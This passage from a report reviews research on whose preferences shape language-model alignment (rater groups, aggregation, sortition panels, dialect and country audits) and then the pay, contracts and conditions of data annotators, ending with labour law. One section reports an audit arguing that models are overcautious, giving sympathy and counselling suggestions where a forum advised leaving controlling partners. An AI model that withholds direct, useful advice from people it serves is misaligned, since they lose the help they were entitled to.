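It is harder to say which group's model was better. Black and conservative participants had found the answers more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower. One explanation is that these participants accepted a wider range of answers, which the models learned to produce. If GPT-4o-mini, which did the scoring, rates emotional awareness more as White liberals do, it would give lower scores to models that correctly learned other people's preferences. Two human experts agreed with its scores about 85% of the time on 50 answers, but their judgement could be biased in the same way. A fairer test would have each group rate the model trained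 on its own feedback.

### What "keeping disagreement" adds

The most striking figure from Ali and colleagues concerns aggregation. They combined the same toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on each version:

| Way of combining the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
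| Keep one rater's choice | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve disagreement because it is a useful signal. But averaging, which also reduces each answer to a single label, worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The results are therefore stronger evidence against majority voting than against aggregation in general.

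Majority voting did barely better than keeping one rater's choice, possibly because ties were common. With about three raters and a five-point scale, the raters could easily all choose different points. The researchers broke such ties at random, so the "majority" was often one person's rating chosen by luck. The problem with the unanimity rule was that it left only about 260 of the 1,761 answers to learn from.

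The measure is also weak evidence that the models served minorities better. Ali and colleagues measured how toxic the models' answers were, and some raters may have dissented because they found an answer harmless. Neither answer in the weight-loss example is toxic, so a 53% improvement on this measure might not help the support group at all.

The same study shows that technical choices can matter more than who the raters are. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with five-point ratings, but by 0.198 when the researchers converted those ratings to two options. The training algorithm made a bigger difference. On combined ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159, but a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO lowered it by only 0.020. By this measure, choosing GRPO over DPO would sacrifice far more of the reduction in toxicity than recruiting only men instead of a balanced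 pool of raters.

### A panel drawn by lottery

Comparing men's ratings with women's shows what happens at the extremes, but developers who worry about representation are more likely to want a balanced pool of raters. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrowed *sortition* from citizens' assemblies. This means choosing people by lottery, here with quotas that make the group resemble a population. Their algorithm picks the lottery that satisfies the quotas and gives the person least likely to be chosen the highest chance of selection.

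Sana and colleagues applied this method to the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable ratings. The quotas matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. One version of the training used only comparisons from a panel of 145 people drawn by the lottery. Another used everyone's comparisons but weighted each person by their chance of selection. As baselines, they also trained models on all the data without weights and on PRISM's own US sample of 230 people.

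To judge the models by a standard that didn't come from PRISM, the researchers used 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on for Collective Constitutional AI. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions about each principle, then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. With Llama 3.1 8B, the weighted version beat the unweighted one 52.0% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 50.6% to 53.4%. The version trained on the panel alone beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time. The three versions ranked in the same order for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, with smaller gaps.

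The 52.0% is probably a better guide to the benefit of representation than the 61.8%. Sana and colleagues prove that weighting by selection chance gives the same training objective as averaging over all the panels the lottery could draw. If the panel won because it resembled the US population, the weighted version should have gained most of the same benefit, but its gain over an even split was only about a sixth as large.

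Something else about the panel may have helped. The researchers gave every model the same number of training steps, so the panel's model went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the model trained on all 57,750 went through them twice. To check whether the panel only caused larger changes to the model, Sana and colleagues shortened that model's training to make the size of the changes match, and the models still ranked in the same order. But they drew only one panel, and its members might have been unusually good judges. To rule that out, they would need to train on several panels, and on groups of 145 people picked without quotas.

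Geography also makes representation a less convincing explanation. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, yet the panel's model beat the model trained on PRISM's US sample 57.6% of the time, on principles written by Americans. Even the 52.0% result reflects two changes, because the weighted version, unlike the unweighted one, also kept people's influence from depending on how many comparisons they had supplied. The test is therefore weak evidence that demographic balance makes a small difference. Such balancing was unlikely to help the support group anyway, because none of the seven quotas would identify it.

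### Models before and after alignment

Audits began before these experiments. In 2023, researchers started giving models multiple-choice questions from opinion polls and comparing their answers with those of the people polled. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) describes two of these early audits. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' political opinions with those of 60 demographic groups in the US. Durmus and colleagues used surveys from many countries and found that a version of Claude tended to agree with Western respondents.

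Those audits made people aware of the problem, but they tested models that are now several generations old, and answering a multiple-choice poll is very different from helping someone who asks for advice. To find out when such leanings arise, Ryan and colleagues compared nine open models from different stages of training, all built on Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B. They tested whether the models were useful to different groups and whether the models shared those groups' opinions.

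The dialect test used transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English, and the model had to name the word. The base models got only about 5% to 8% right in each dialect. Training one version of Mistral to imitate example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian. Alignment improved accuracy for all three dialects, but it widened the largest gap between them from about 1 point to as much as 17.

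The results across languages were more positive. Although the developers mainly targeted English, reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never got significantly worse. On a task of finding answers in a passage, two of the four finished chat models improved in most languages, but another got significantly worse in six. All four got worse in Bengali. Ryan and colleagues traced much of this to the example answers. About 13% of the examples behind one of the improved models were in languages other than English, apparently by accident, but only 71 of them were in Bengali. The examples for the model that got worse in six languages were 99.9% English.

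To study opinions, the researchers used 245 poll questions that people in seven countries had answered. Alignment made the models agree more with Americans relative to people in Jordan, China and Nigeria, typically by 2 to 5 percentage points. For Llama 2, the gap between agreement with Americans and agreement with Jordanians grew from 0.3 to 4.5 points. Agreement with Americans did not change significantly relative to Germans or Australians.

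All four chat models moved towards American opinions, but only one, Llama 2 Chat, had learned from human preference comparisons. The other three had learned from GPT-4's judgements, so the shift can't simply be blamed on American crowdworkers. Human annotators may still have had some influence, since GPT-4 had itself learned from human feedback. But the dialect gap in the Mistral models mostly appeared when they imitated example answers, before any preference training, and preference comparisons changed it much less.

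Biased feedback may not always produce a biased model. Ryan and colleagues tested an open reward model called Starling on 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. It rated almost every other country below the US, and its ranking closely matched how Americans had rated countries in a Gallup poll. But the ranking from the language model trained with Starling stayed close to that of its base model. This may be because such questions hadn't come up in training, since a reward model can only change behaviour on the kinds of prompts used in training.

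### Audits by community

Audits based on polls compare models with nations or demographic groups, while newer audits compare them with communities that have their own norms. In one newer audit, Lin and Wei's CommunityBench, even the best model usually failed to pick a Reddit community's favourite reply. The benchmark's other tasks help to show what the models lacked.

In one task, a model is given a post, several replies and each reply's share of the votes, and has to identify the community they came from. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. It kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the votes, so it was mostly recognising the topic and style of writing. It correctly predicted a community's favourite reply only 39% of the time. Evidently, a model can identify a community without having learned much about what that community values.

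A larger model didn't help much either. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 picked the favourite reply 36.8% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the 7-billion version. Lin and Wei got better results when they gave models more information about the community, especially its raw conversations. Some of the gap therefore comes from information the model lacks when it answers, and closing that part may not require better feedback during training.

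van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, looked at one Reddit community in more depth. On r/relationship_advice, people describe problems with their partners and readers vote on the replies. He compared the highest-voted suitable comment on each of 11,565 posts with advice from four inexpensive, widely used models, using word lists to measure features such as how strongly the advice favoured leaving.

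The models often identified the same problems as the commenters but were much less likely to advise action. When a husband monitored his wife's phone and timed her trips to the grocery store, the top comment told her she didn't need his permission and should plan her exit. GPT-4.1-nano expressed sympathy and suggested a conversation about boundaries or couples counselling. Even on 891 posts where all four models had classified the problem as harmful, their average score for advice to leave was 0.39, compared with 0.64 for the community.

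van Nuenen also looked at 153 posts where at least 70% of the comments used language favouring leaving. He argues that the models' caution is excessive because the gap was widest on these posts, where the community was surest:

| Source of advice | Leave score, all posts | Leave score, 153 high-consensus posts |
|---|---|---|
| Top Reddit comment | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.37 | 0.57 |
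| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.20 | 0.34 |

But he chose those posts because their comments favoured leaving, which raises the community's score by design. The models' scores rose too. As a share of the community's score, DeepSeek's fell slightly, from 69% to 64%, while the other three models' rose by a few points. The models seem to respond to the seriousness of a situation but start out much more cautious.

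The audit shows a large difference in style but not which advice is better. van Nuenen stresses that he doesn't treat the community as a gold standard. Its voters reward blunt verdicts, and its readers hear only one side of a relationship. The forum is also hardly a small community, with more than half a million comments in the four months he studied. Its complaint is almost the opposite of the eating-disorder group's, whose members might welcome a reply that starts with sympathy and questions. A developer who made the default advice blunter to satisfy the forum could easily make it worse for the eating-disorder group.

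### Finding out where a gap comes from

Suppose an audit finds that a model keeps giving calorie targets to members of the support group. The cause may be that the base model's training text contained far more diet plans than conversations about recovery, or that the example answers the model imitated were all practical. The candidate responses may have been four versions of the same plan, the guidelines may have rewarded detail, or the annotators may have preferred detail themselves. Each of these would produce the same answers, so comparing finished models with the group's wishes cannot identify the cause.

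van Nuenen's test of a different prompt narrows the possibilities a little. When he told the models to reply as a commenter on the forum would, the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%, so the models could partly produce the community's style and usually didn't. In contrast, they became even less likely to give explicit permission to act relative to offering sympathy. As he says, the study can't separate the effects of alignment, training data and model design.

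To identify a cause, researchers have to change one thing and keep the others fixed, or at least compare a model before and after a single stage of training:

| Possible source | Comparison that helps | What researchers have found |
|---|---|---|
| Text behind the base model | The same model before and after alignment | Views of countries stayed close to the base model's (Ryan and colleagues) |
| Example answers | The same model before and after imitation | Most of the dialect gap in Mistral models appeared here (Ryan and colleagues) |
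| Candidate responses | The same preference applied to different answers | Success rose from about chance to 70–90% (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) |
| Annotators | The same kind of answers rated by different people | Scores differed by 0.035 to 0.049 (Ali and colleagues) |
| Aggregation | The same ratings combined differently | Averaging clearly beat majority voting (Ali and colleagues) |
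| Guidelines | The same people and answers under different instructions | None of these studies tested this |

The effect sizes in this table aren't directly comparable, because the studies measured different things on different models. The clearest effect so far comes from candidate responses, which critics of crowdwork rarely mention. The lack of a test of guidelines is a serious gap, because developers can answer almost any finding about annotators by saying that annotators were supposed to follow instructions.

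These causes can also hide one another. Sana and colleagues found little benefit from reweighting PRISM's participants, but they trained on PRISM's original answers, which varied too little in the values they expressed for a model to learn from even a perfectly consistent annotator. Their result may therefore underestimate how much a different pool of participants could help if the answers were more varied. Testing this would require an experiment that varies both the participants and the answers, with the same groups of people choosing among ordinary answers and deliberately varied ones.

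## Pay, contracts and supervision in data work

Most of the people in these training experiments were research participants giving their own opinions, and GPT-4o sometimes replaced them. People who judge answers for a commercial developer usually work for a separate company, which sets their pay, checks their work and can stop giving them work. Critics who think these conditions affect annotators' judgments first need evidence that the conditions put annotators under pressure. Low pay and insecure contracts matter to the workers whether or not they change the labels.

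### From AI company to worker

In March 2026, Silva mapped part of this market for the Dutch research group SOMO in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*. A business database listed almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together used at least 30 vendors, with 18 supplying Amazon and 15 each supplying Google and Microsoft. Silva relied on news reports, union statements and company publications, so the real numbers are probably higher. The map covers all data work, including labelling for self-driving cars, not just judgements of chatbots' answers.

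Vendors follow two main models. Outsourcing firms such as Sama and TELUS Digital usually hire workers as employees or on contract, then deliver the finished work to the client. Platforms such as Clickworker and Outlier offer tasks to a large pool of people who work online as independent contractors. These platforms often pay by the task, and only if the client accepts the work. When work runs out, a platform can stop offering tasks, while an outsourcing firm has to lay people off.

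Some companies are both outsourcing firms and platforms. Silva classes Appen as an outsourcing firm, but it also runs a platform where people compete for tasks. Scale AI, which helped OpenAI recruit annotators for InstructGPT, owns Remotasks and, as AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* notes, Outlier.

Outsourcing firms also hire other firms. A person who rates Google's AI answers may work for Digitive, a staffing company that supplies workers to GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese group Hitachi. GlobalLogic has the contract with Google. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) lists at least seven such subcontractors under GlobalLogic. Their temporary employees get no paid holidays, and their contractors get neither paid holidays nor paid sick leave, so people doing similar work for the same client can have different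 terms.

Data workers may not know which company is ultimately in charge of their work. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* cites an investigation that found Kenyan labellers on Remotasks did not know that Scale AI owned the platform. Not knowing this makes it harder for them to complain to the company with the most power over their conditions.

Silva found data-work vendors that got between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client, while the large technology companies that hire them spread their work over many vendors and could move it elsewhere. Clients don't set every wage, but a vendor that depends on one client has little room to refuse a lower price or a tighter deadline.

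### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

The best-known case involves Sama, which also moderated content for Facebook. In January 2023, TIME reported that Sama had paid workers in Kenya as little as $1.32 an hour in take-home wages to review tens of thousands of passages of toxic text for OpenAI. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the passages included hate speech and detailed descriptions of murder, rape and child sexual abuse. OpenAI wanted the labels so that ChatGPT could detect such language and filter it out of its answers.

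The workers were identifying harmful text instead of choosing between two answers, but their labels still count as alignment data.

TIME found that OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, more than nine times the workers' lowest wage. Sama replied that this rate also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, team leaders and quality checks, and that workers could take home up to $3.74 an hour. Workers told TIME that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, but Sama put the figure at 70. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

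Sama's profit can't be calculated from the difference between the price and the wage alone, since supervision and offices also cost money. But even the highest wage in Sama's reply was less than a third of what OpenAI paid. A developer can therefore pay a vendor what looks like a decent hourly rate while the worker receives far less.

OpenAI's reply is also typical of the industry. Silva reports that when workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have denied being their employers and pointed to the vendors.

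### Hourly pay and unpaid hours

The most detailed evidence on workers in the United States comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. For the study, the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often TELUS, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their jobs ranged from rating search results to training language models.

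Respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour and had a median of 29 paid hours a week. AWU-CWA and TechEquity multiply these over a full year to get $22,620. This figure indicates how little the work pays by itself, but it isn't the respondents' typical income, since 55% of them had at least one other job. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly for food or health care.

Full-time employees had a median wage of $21 an hour and part-time employees $14.60. Independent contractors earned $20.50, but US law gives them no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. They also did more unpaid work, with 56% saying they weren't paid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

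Waiting for tasks reduces the effective hourly wage further. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for work, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits unpaid for another eight effectively earns about $11.76 an hour. More than half also took unpaid tests to qualify for jobs, and passing a test didn't guarantee work.

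Only 22 people had worked out their hourly pay with waiting time included, and 16 of them (73%) believed it had fallen below the minimum wage at some point. People who already suspect they are underpaid are more likely to do this calculation.

Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed 776 people in 100 countries who worked through 16 online platforms. About 31% had sometimes not been paid for their work, and 38% had been paid late. Only 35% felt secure about their earnings all or most of the time. The sample included translators and other freelancers as well as data workers, and Fairwork didn't intend it to be representative.

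Fairwork also describes a Peruvian data worker, whom it calls Alejandra. She spent six to nine hours a day on Appen and aimed to earn $10 to $15, or about $1.10 to $2.50 an hour. On some days she earned only $1 or $3 because so many people were competing for the same tasks. She received alerts when work was available, but it had often gone by the time she reached her computer. A Venezuelan labeller in Colombia told AFP (2025) that she earned 5 to 25 US cents per task and used five platforms.

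Some projects pay far more, including the one that produced Meta's Community Alignment dataset.

| Workers | Pay in US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller in Colombia | $0.05 to $0.25 a task | AFP |
| Data worker in Peru | A goal of $10 to $15 a day, sometimes $1 to $3 | Fairwork |
| Sama workers in Kenya, on OpenAI's project | From $1.32 an hour, take-home | Stanford Social Innovation Review |
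| Part-time employees in the US | $14.60 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Independent contractors in the US | $20.50 an hour (median) | AWU-CWA and TechEquity |
| Community Alignment annotators in five countries | $28 to $90 an hour | *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* |

The table exaggerates the differences in living standards, because a dollar buys more in Nairobi than in New York. It also mixes individual accounts with survey medians. A fairer comparison is with the local minimum wage, which is one of the standards Fairwork uses.

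### How the platforms score

Fairwork rates platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Eight of the 16 platforms in its 2025 ratings scored 2 or less. Several of the platforms that researchers and developers have used to recruit annotators did badly:

| Platform | Score out of 10 | Link to alignment data |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | Recruited participants for PRISM |
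| Appen | 3 | Supplied workers who trained Google's Gemini |
| Remotasks | 2 | Owned by Scale AI |
| Upwork | 1 | Used by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2022 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 0 | Used by Anthropic in 2022 |

None of these five platforms earned Fairwork's point for showing that most workers receive at least their local minimum wage. Fairwork gives a point only when it finds clear evidence that a platform meets a standard, so a company that publishes little and doesn't cooperate can score zero. A missing point therefore doesn't prove that most workers earn less than the minimum wage. Appen did supply evidence of a minimum-wage policy, but it couldn't earn the point because it had failed an earlier test on paying for all completed work.

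A high Fairwork score doesn't prove that working conditions are good. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelance platform, rose from 1 to 8 after it worked with Fairwork and rewrote its terms, but Fairwork warns that someone still has to check whether the new rules help workers in practice.

The companies dispute some of this. Scale AI told Silva that Fairwork's assessment was too subjective and that safeguards keep earnings on Remotasks at or above the local minimum wage. Appen said it had since introduced pay rates that guarantee everyone the equivalent of the minimum wage. Silva counters Scale AI's claim with a 2025 Equal Times report in which the company's workers in the Philippines described earning less than the legal minimum and having no health insurance or paid leave. Workers' accounts and company statements can't settle the question, but an independent audit of payment records could.

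### The market for experts

As models have improved, developers have looked for people who can judge specialised work. Mercor began in 2023 by matching engineers with technology companies, then began supplying professionals to AI developers because so many developers asked for them. It reports that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

Handshake, a jobs platform with more than 500,000 PhD holders among its users, has grown even faster. According to AI for Social Impact's *Deep Dive*, Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion later that year. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* cites an estimate that the whole data labelling market was worth $1.2 billion in 2024. That estimate may have been too low or left out much of this expert work.

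A degree doesn't guarantee well-paid or specialised work. One respondent with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a vendor had recruited biology experts and then given them almost the same tasks as everyone else. A former Outlier worker with business expertise described losing marks when a reviewer without that background judged an answer differently. Contractors in the survey earned a median of $20.50 an hour, which suggests that many earn far less than the top rates.

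The shift to experts also affects who is represented. Recruiting by degree would help a developer find a dietitian for the weight-loss prompt, but it would not help them find people who have recovered from an eating disorder.

### Losing access to work

Platforms often use automated systems to suspend people who miss a target or appear to break a rule. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid while suspended. A former Outlier worker asked why they had lost access and got what looked like a template reply. Three months later a manager got the account restored, so the worker concluded that an automated system had flagged it without good reason.

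In September 2024, the day after Alejandra earned $30, her daily limit, she found that a client of Appen had deactivated her account. An automated email listed possible reasons, such as poor work or connecting from another country, but she says none of them applied. Four months later, she still didn't know why her account had been deactivated.

These are the workers' own accounts, and platforms do have to deal with fraud. Krista Pawloski, who works on Amazon Mechanical Turk, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that platforms say they withhold details to avoid helping scammers. That explains why a platform might be vague about how it detects fraud, but it is a weaker reason for refusing to let a person review the case.

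A client's decision can take work from many people at once. In 2023, Appen's US workers on a Google project won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after a campaign supported by the Alphabet Workers Union. The next year Google ended its Appen contract, which had supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to other suppliers. Silva presents no evidence that the pay rise caused the decision, though the timing may look suspicious. Appen cut at least 100 direct employees, and nobody outside the company knows how many contractors lost work.

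In June 2025, Meta announced that it would buy 49% of Scale AI. Google, a rival of Meta, reportedly ended work worth about $150 million, roughly a fifth of Scale AI's revenue, and other clients also left. A month later, Scale AI cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. The company told Silva there was no evidence linking Meta's investment to contributors' earnings or opportunities.

Sama dismissed more than 1,000 workers in Nairobi in April 2026 after Meta ended a contract. Employees of an outsourcing firm generally have more legal protection, such as notice or severance pay, than people who work through a platform. But they can still lose their jobs if the firm has no other client for the work.

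The threat of losing work may matter more to annotators than the hourly rate. An annotator who depends on one vendor has good reason to avoid a reviewer's disapproval, especially if suspensions come without explanation.

### Time limits, secrecy and distressing material

Vendors supervise much of this work through time limits and accuracy scores. About 69% of the US respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those thought this time was often too short to do the task accurately. One TELUS worker described having five minutes to check a video that might last three hours, with no extra pay for taking longer. A former worker said that on some Outlier projects, a task that took more than an hour expired and paid nothing.

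Clients can add to this pressure. An anonymous Digitive worker recalled a meeting in which the person in charge of rating projects for Google told workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the vendor hadn't won the project yet. This is only one worker's account, but it fits Silva's description of vendors competing for a few large customers.

Workers often don't know what counts as good work. Only 14% of respondents said their employer had made the standards for staying in the job completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker described a target of 97% accuracy and instructions that didn't cover many of the answers that came up. Accuracy in this work generally means agreement with a reviewer or a reference answer, so a worker who disagrees for a good reason can look careless.

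Secrecy agreements make it harder to discuss such problems. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that these agreements are widespread in data work, though the survey gives no percentage. A Digitive worker complained that they stop people from describing their experience on a CV. Secrecy also affects communities outside the company. If a member of the eating-disorder support group took an annotation job and saw guidelines that rewarded calorie targets, a broad agreement could stop them from telling the group.

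Developers have legitimate reasons for some secrecy, such as protecting unreleased models and users' private conversations. A narrower confidentiality agreement could protect those things while allowing workers to talk about their pay and conditions.

Some work is also distressing. About 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could refuse or move to another project, but 11% said they would be fired for refusing. The option to refuse may mean little when no other work is available, and one TELUS worker feared that opting out would leave them without any tasks.

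Respondents described watching videos of deaths and animal torture, and rating text about suicide and child abuse. 62% said their employer provided no mental health support, while 22% had access to online therapy. Only 1% had a time limit on exposure to such material. The survey is better evidence of what employers fail to provide than of how much harm the work causes, which it can't measure because it included no diagnoses or comparison with people in other jobs.

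Job insecurity can also affect workers' health. Pawloski described leaving computers on overnight and starting work at 3 a.m. when a good job appeared. Alejandra reported anxiety and back pain, and in 2023 she had surgery for a torn retina and couldn't work for two months, with no sick pay. Her account doesn't establish that screen work caused the injury.

### What workers value, and who answers surveys

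Many people want this work despite these problems. Respondents to the US survey valued being able to work from home and choose their hours, particularly those who were ill, disabled or caring for someone. About a third of respondents reported a disability. A GlobalLogic contractor had moved to online work after catching Covid three times while working on a campus. Several people said they would happily stay if the pay and conditions improved.

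A Kenyan freelancer whom Fairwork calls Abdi started on Remotasks and moved to other platforms while studying. He supported himself with the income and said the work had taught him useful skills, but he objected to Fiverr's 20% commission and its 14-day hold on earnings. Flexibility benefits him and many others, but platforms can offer it without unpaid waiting or unexplained suspensions.

The US survey probably attracted people with complaints. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested it on union members, then posted it on social media and passed it through workers' networks. Their invitation to workers, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, states that the findings would support organisations trying to "build worker power". Contented workers with no interest in a union had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

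Nobody knows how large this bias is, but its possible effect is easy to calculate. If a share *s* of respondents have had some experience, and such people were *r* times as likely as others to respond, then the true share is

s / (s + r × (1 − s))

If people who had been suspended were three times as likely to take part in the survey, the true rate of suspension would be 13% instead of 31%. If workers who wait at least three hours a week were also three times as likely to take part, their true share would be 39% instead of 66%. Both problems would still affect many people.

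The survey could also understate problems, because workers who had lost their accounts for good, or had left over low pay, might no longer belong to the networks where it circulated. Fairwork's sample offers a partial check against bias from angry respondents. Fairwork recruited most participants through the platforms and paid them for their time, so they had less reason to take part out of anger, yet nearly a third had done work without receiving payment.

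Neither unions nor vendors are neutral sources of evidence. In December 2025, The National (2025) pointed out in *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* that Scale AI had commissioned the report. The best evidence would come from a random sample of workers drawn from vendors' payrolls and account lists, but researchers don't have those lists.

### Workers' organisations

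Data workers rarely share a workplace, and on platforms they compete for the same tasks, which makes organising difficult. In Kenya they have formed the Data Labelers Association, partly to make their work better known. AFP reported in October 2025 that the association was about to publish a code of conduct to seek better conditions from the large platforms. Kenya did not yet have a law regulating data annotation, so the association was appealing to companies rather than the courts.

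Other groups have used ordinary union methods. In Dublin, workers at Covalen, which provides AI training and other services for Meta, went on strike in January 2026 for union recognition and better pay. In the United States, contractors who worked on Google Help for the outsourcing firm Accenture negotiated a contract in 2024. It guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks of severance pay, and it bans software that tracks keystrokes and mouse movements. These terms address several of the problems survey respondents described.

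Organising can also be risky. Silva cites media reports from September 2025 that GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after raising concerns about pay and conditions. At Appen, a client ended its whole contract soon after workers campaigned successfully, though not necessarily because of the campaign.

Fairwork found that none of the platforms it rated bargained with a body representing their workers. Six had acknowledged workers' right to organise or offered a way to resolve disputes, which is a much smaller commitment.

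### Employment status and the courts

Much of a worker's legal protection depends on whether they count as an employee. Platforms generally classify workers as independent contractors and point out that workers choose when and how much to work. Workers who challenge this argue that a company controls them like an employer when it sets the pay, times each task and can cut off their access.

Scale AI has reportedly settled lawsuits alleging that it misclassified and underpaid workers under California law. The National also cites reports that the US Department of Labor investigated the company's compliance with federal rules on wages and working conditions, then dropped the case. Neither outcome establishes whether the workers were employees, because a settlement usually ends a case without a ruling on the main question and an agency can drop an investigation for many reasons.

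Some contracts make such cases harder to bring. Intercept Brasil found in 2024 that a platform used by Google required workers to give up the right to sue collectively. A worker who has lost $200 can rarely afford to pursue a claim alone.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, passed in 2024, aims to make it easier to determine whether platform workers are employees. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put its rules into national law. They must presume that a person is an employee when the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. People who really are self-employed also get some rights, including information about automated decisions that affect them.

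Fairwork welcomes the directive because, unlike most such laws, it covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. But it protects only people who do the work in the EU, so it wouldn't help a labeller in Nairobi or Lima, even if the client were a European company.

### ILO Convention No. 193

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards. On 12 June 2026, its annual conference adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The US and New Zealand governments voted against it, and the UK and Indian governments abstained.

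The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers workers of any employment status, whether they work online or in a particular place, so it includes people who label data through a platform. Governments may exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if they consult both sides and explain their reasons. Jeroen Beirnaert of the International Trade Union Confederation warned in *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation* (The Straits Times) that some workers could lose protection through such exclusions.

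Commentators disagree about whether the Convention guarantees contractors a minimum wage. The National Law Review lists the minimum wage among the protections that apply regardless of status. Mondaq's *ILO Adopts A Convention Governing Platform Workers* likewise says governments should ensure it for platform workers in general. Subasinghe disagrees in *Making Gig Work Pay*, even though, as legal director of a federation of transport unions, he would have good reason to prefer the broader reading.

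The text supports Subasinghe. Article 10 has three parts, and each uses different wording:

| Part of Article 10 | Who it covers | What a government must do |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1 | All platform workers | Ensure that they get what they are owed, in full and on time |
| Paragraph 2 | Workers "in an employment relationship" | Ensure at least the minimum wage, if there is one, and compensation for expenses under national law |
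| Paragraph 3 | Workers who are not employees | Consider extending these measures to them |

A government could therefore consider a minimum wage for contractors, decide against it and still comply. But Subasinghe points out that paragraph 3 is the first provision in an ILO convention to raise the possibility of extending these protections to self-employed people, and governments would have to report on what they had done about it. Article 9 may matter more, because it requires governments to classify workers mainly by how they actually work and get paid. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) also treats correct classification as a key issue. But the Convention doesn't presume that anyone is an employee, whereas the EU directive does in some cases.

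Suppose Peru ratified the Convention and applied it fully to someone in Alejandra's position. When her account disappeared, she could ask for a written explanation and a review of any automated decision, and the platform would have to involve a person. It would also have to pay her on time for completed work. If Peruvian law treated her as an employee, she would be entitled to the minimum wage, but as a contractor she could still earn $1 on a bad day.

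The Convention doesn't directly mention her hours of waiting, so their status would remain a matter of interpretation. Subasinghe argues that older ILO conventions already count time at an employer's disposal as working time, but that argument is much easier to make for employees.

The Convention would probably do less for Sama's workers. It defines a platform as a business that uses automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate work, which may not describe an outsourcing firm with ordinary managers. It does cover intermediaries in a platform's supply chain, so whether the workers are covered could depend on how a particular project is run. Even where the Convention applies, its ban on dismissals for discriminatory or otherwise unlawful reasons would not usually cover dismissals caused by the loss of a large client.

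These protections cannot take effect until the Convention comes into force, 12 months after two countries have registered their ratifications. That could not happen before June 2027, even if two countries had ratified on the day of the vote. In September 2026 the government of Mauritius favoured ratification but was still checking the text against its own laws, according to allAfrica's *Économie des plateformes*. The following month, unions from eight Latin American countries were still campaigning for their governments to ratify, according to iProfesional's *Trabajadores de Uber y Rappi lanzan plan de lucha regional*. Their members mostly drive or make deliveries, but a government that ratifies in response will also have to decide how to enforce the rules for people who label data at home for a company abroad.

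## How working conditions and task design shape the labels

Peter and Devlin argue that annotators put the client's expectations before their own views. If so, hiring a more diverse workforce may do little to diversify the labels. Fieldwork gives good evidence that supervision rewards agreement with the client. It is harder to show that annotators would otherwise have recorded their own views, partly because people don't always have a settled view of a chatbot's answer.

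### How a sincere answer becomes an error

A developer can narrow the range of judgements before labelling begins by screening annotators for agreement with its researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Those who pass get guidelines on what to look for. A reviewer or a program then compares their labels with an expected answer, and annotators lose the work if their labels differ from it too often.

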